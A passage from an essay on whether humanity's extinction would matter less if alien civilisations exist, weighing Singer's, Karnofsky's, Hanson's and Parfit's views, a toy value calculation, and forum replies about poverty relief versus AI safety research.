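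He answers with Fermi's question, "Where is everybody?" Karnofsky had used the 2018 paper to argue that intelligent life is probably so rare that we may be the only example in our galaxy. Singer accepts that this could be true. The paper puts the odds that we are alone in the galaxy at only about even, unless you also assume that civilisations spread and that we would notice them.

Our extinction might matter less if others would replace us. Suppose a future in which our descendants settle a region of space is worth 100, one in which others settle it is worth 60, and there is a 50% chance that others would come if we died out. Our extinction would then lose 70 (100 minus half of 60), compared with 100 if we were certainly alone. Nobody knows what alien civilisations would value, so the 60 could as easily be 100, or less than zero. If their future would be better than ours, our survival might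 even prevent the better outcome.

But replacements would probably arrive late. In the model of expanding civilisations by Hanson and his colleagues, our descendants would meet another one in roughly 200 million to two billion years. If we died out, nobody would travel from our side to meet them, so they would take longer to reach the Earth. By then, much or all of the billion years that the planet may stay habitable would have passed. Most of the 10¹⁶ lives in the Earth-only future would therefore be lost even if aliens came later. Aliens could replace mainly the much larger futures, in which people fill galaxies for billions of years.

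Others hold that the value of human survival doesn't depend on who else exists. Extinction would kill 8.3 billion people, and their deaths would be no less bad if a distant planet were inhabited. Scheffler's point that much of what people do now depends on later generations also holds whether or not aliens exist. Even on the total view, a good human life adds the same value whether there are no aliens or trillions, unless humans and aliens compete for the same space.

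Parfit's claim therefore needs an extra premise. It could be that if we were not alone, others would take our place, or that it matters, beyond the number of good lives, that somebody is left to understand the universe or make it worthwhile. Many people would accept the second premise and think it worse to lose the last intelligent species than one of a thousand. Someone who accepts neither can still think extinction would be a disaster, but our being alone would not make it worse.

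The reason we are alone also affects what our efforts can achieve. If life rarely gets this far, humanity may have a long future to protect, but if almost every civilisation soon destroys itself, surviving this century would probably gain us little time. Someone who can't tell which is true should give more weight to the first case when deciding what to do, because lowering the risk could make a large difference in that case.

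Singer worries that people who conclude that survival outweighs everything else might treat present problems as trivial and almost any action that improves the odds of survival as justified. He points out that Marx never expected a regime governing in his name to terrorise its people. He recommends reducing the risk in ways that also help people now, and suggests that helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely to reduce it as almost anything else.

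A commenter on the forum copy of his essay replied that people could abuse any moral view that ranks some problems above others, including Singer's own view of animal farming. Another commenter doubted that fighting poverty would reduce existential risk as much as work aimed directly at it, such as AI safety research. Singer gives no evidence that it would. His warning about extreme measures doesn't depend on that claim, since a government can monitor dangerous germs or test AI systems without sacrificing anyone alive today.
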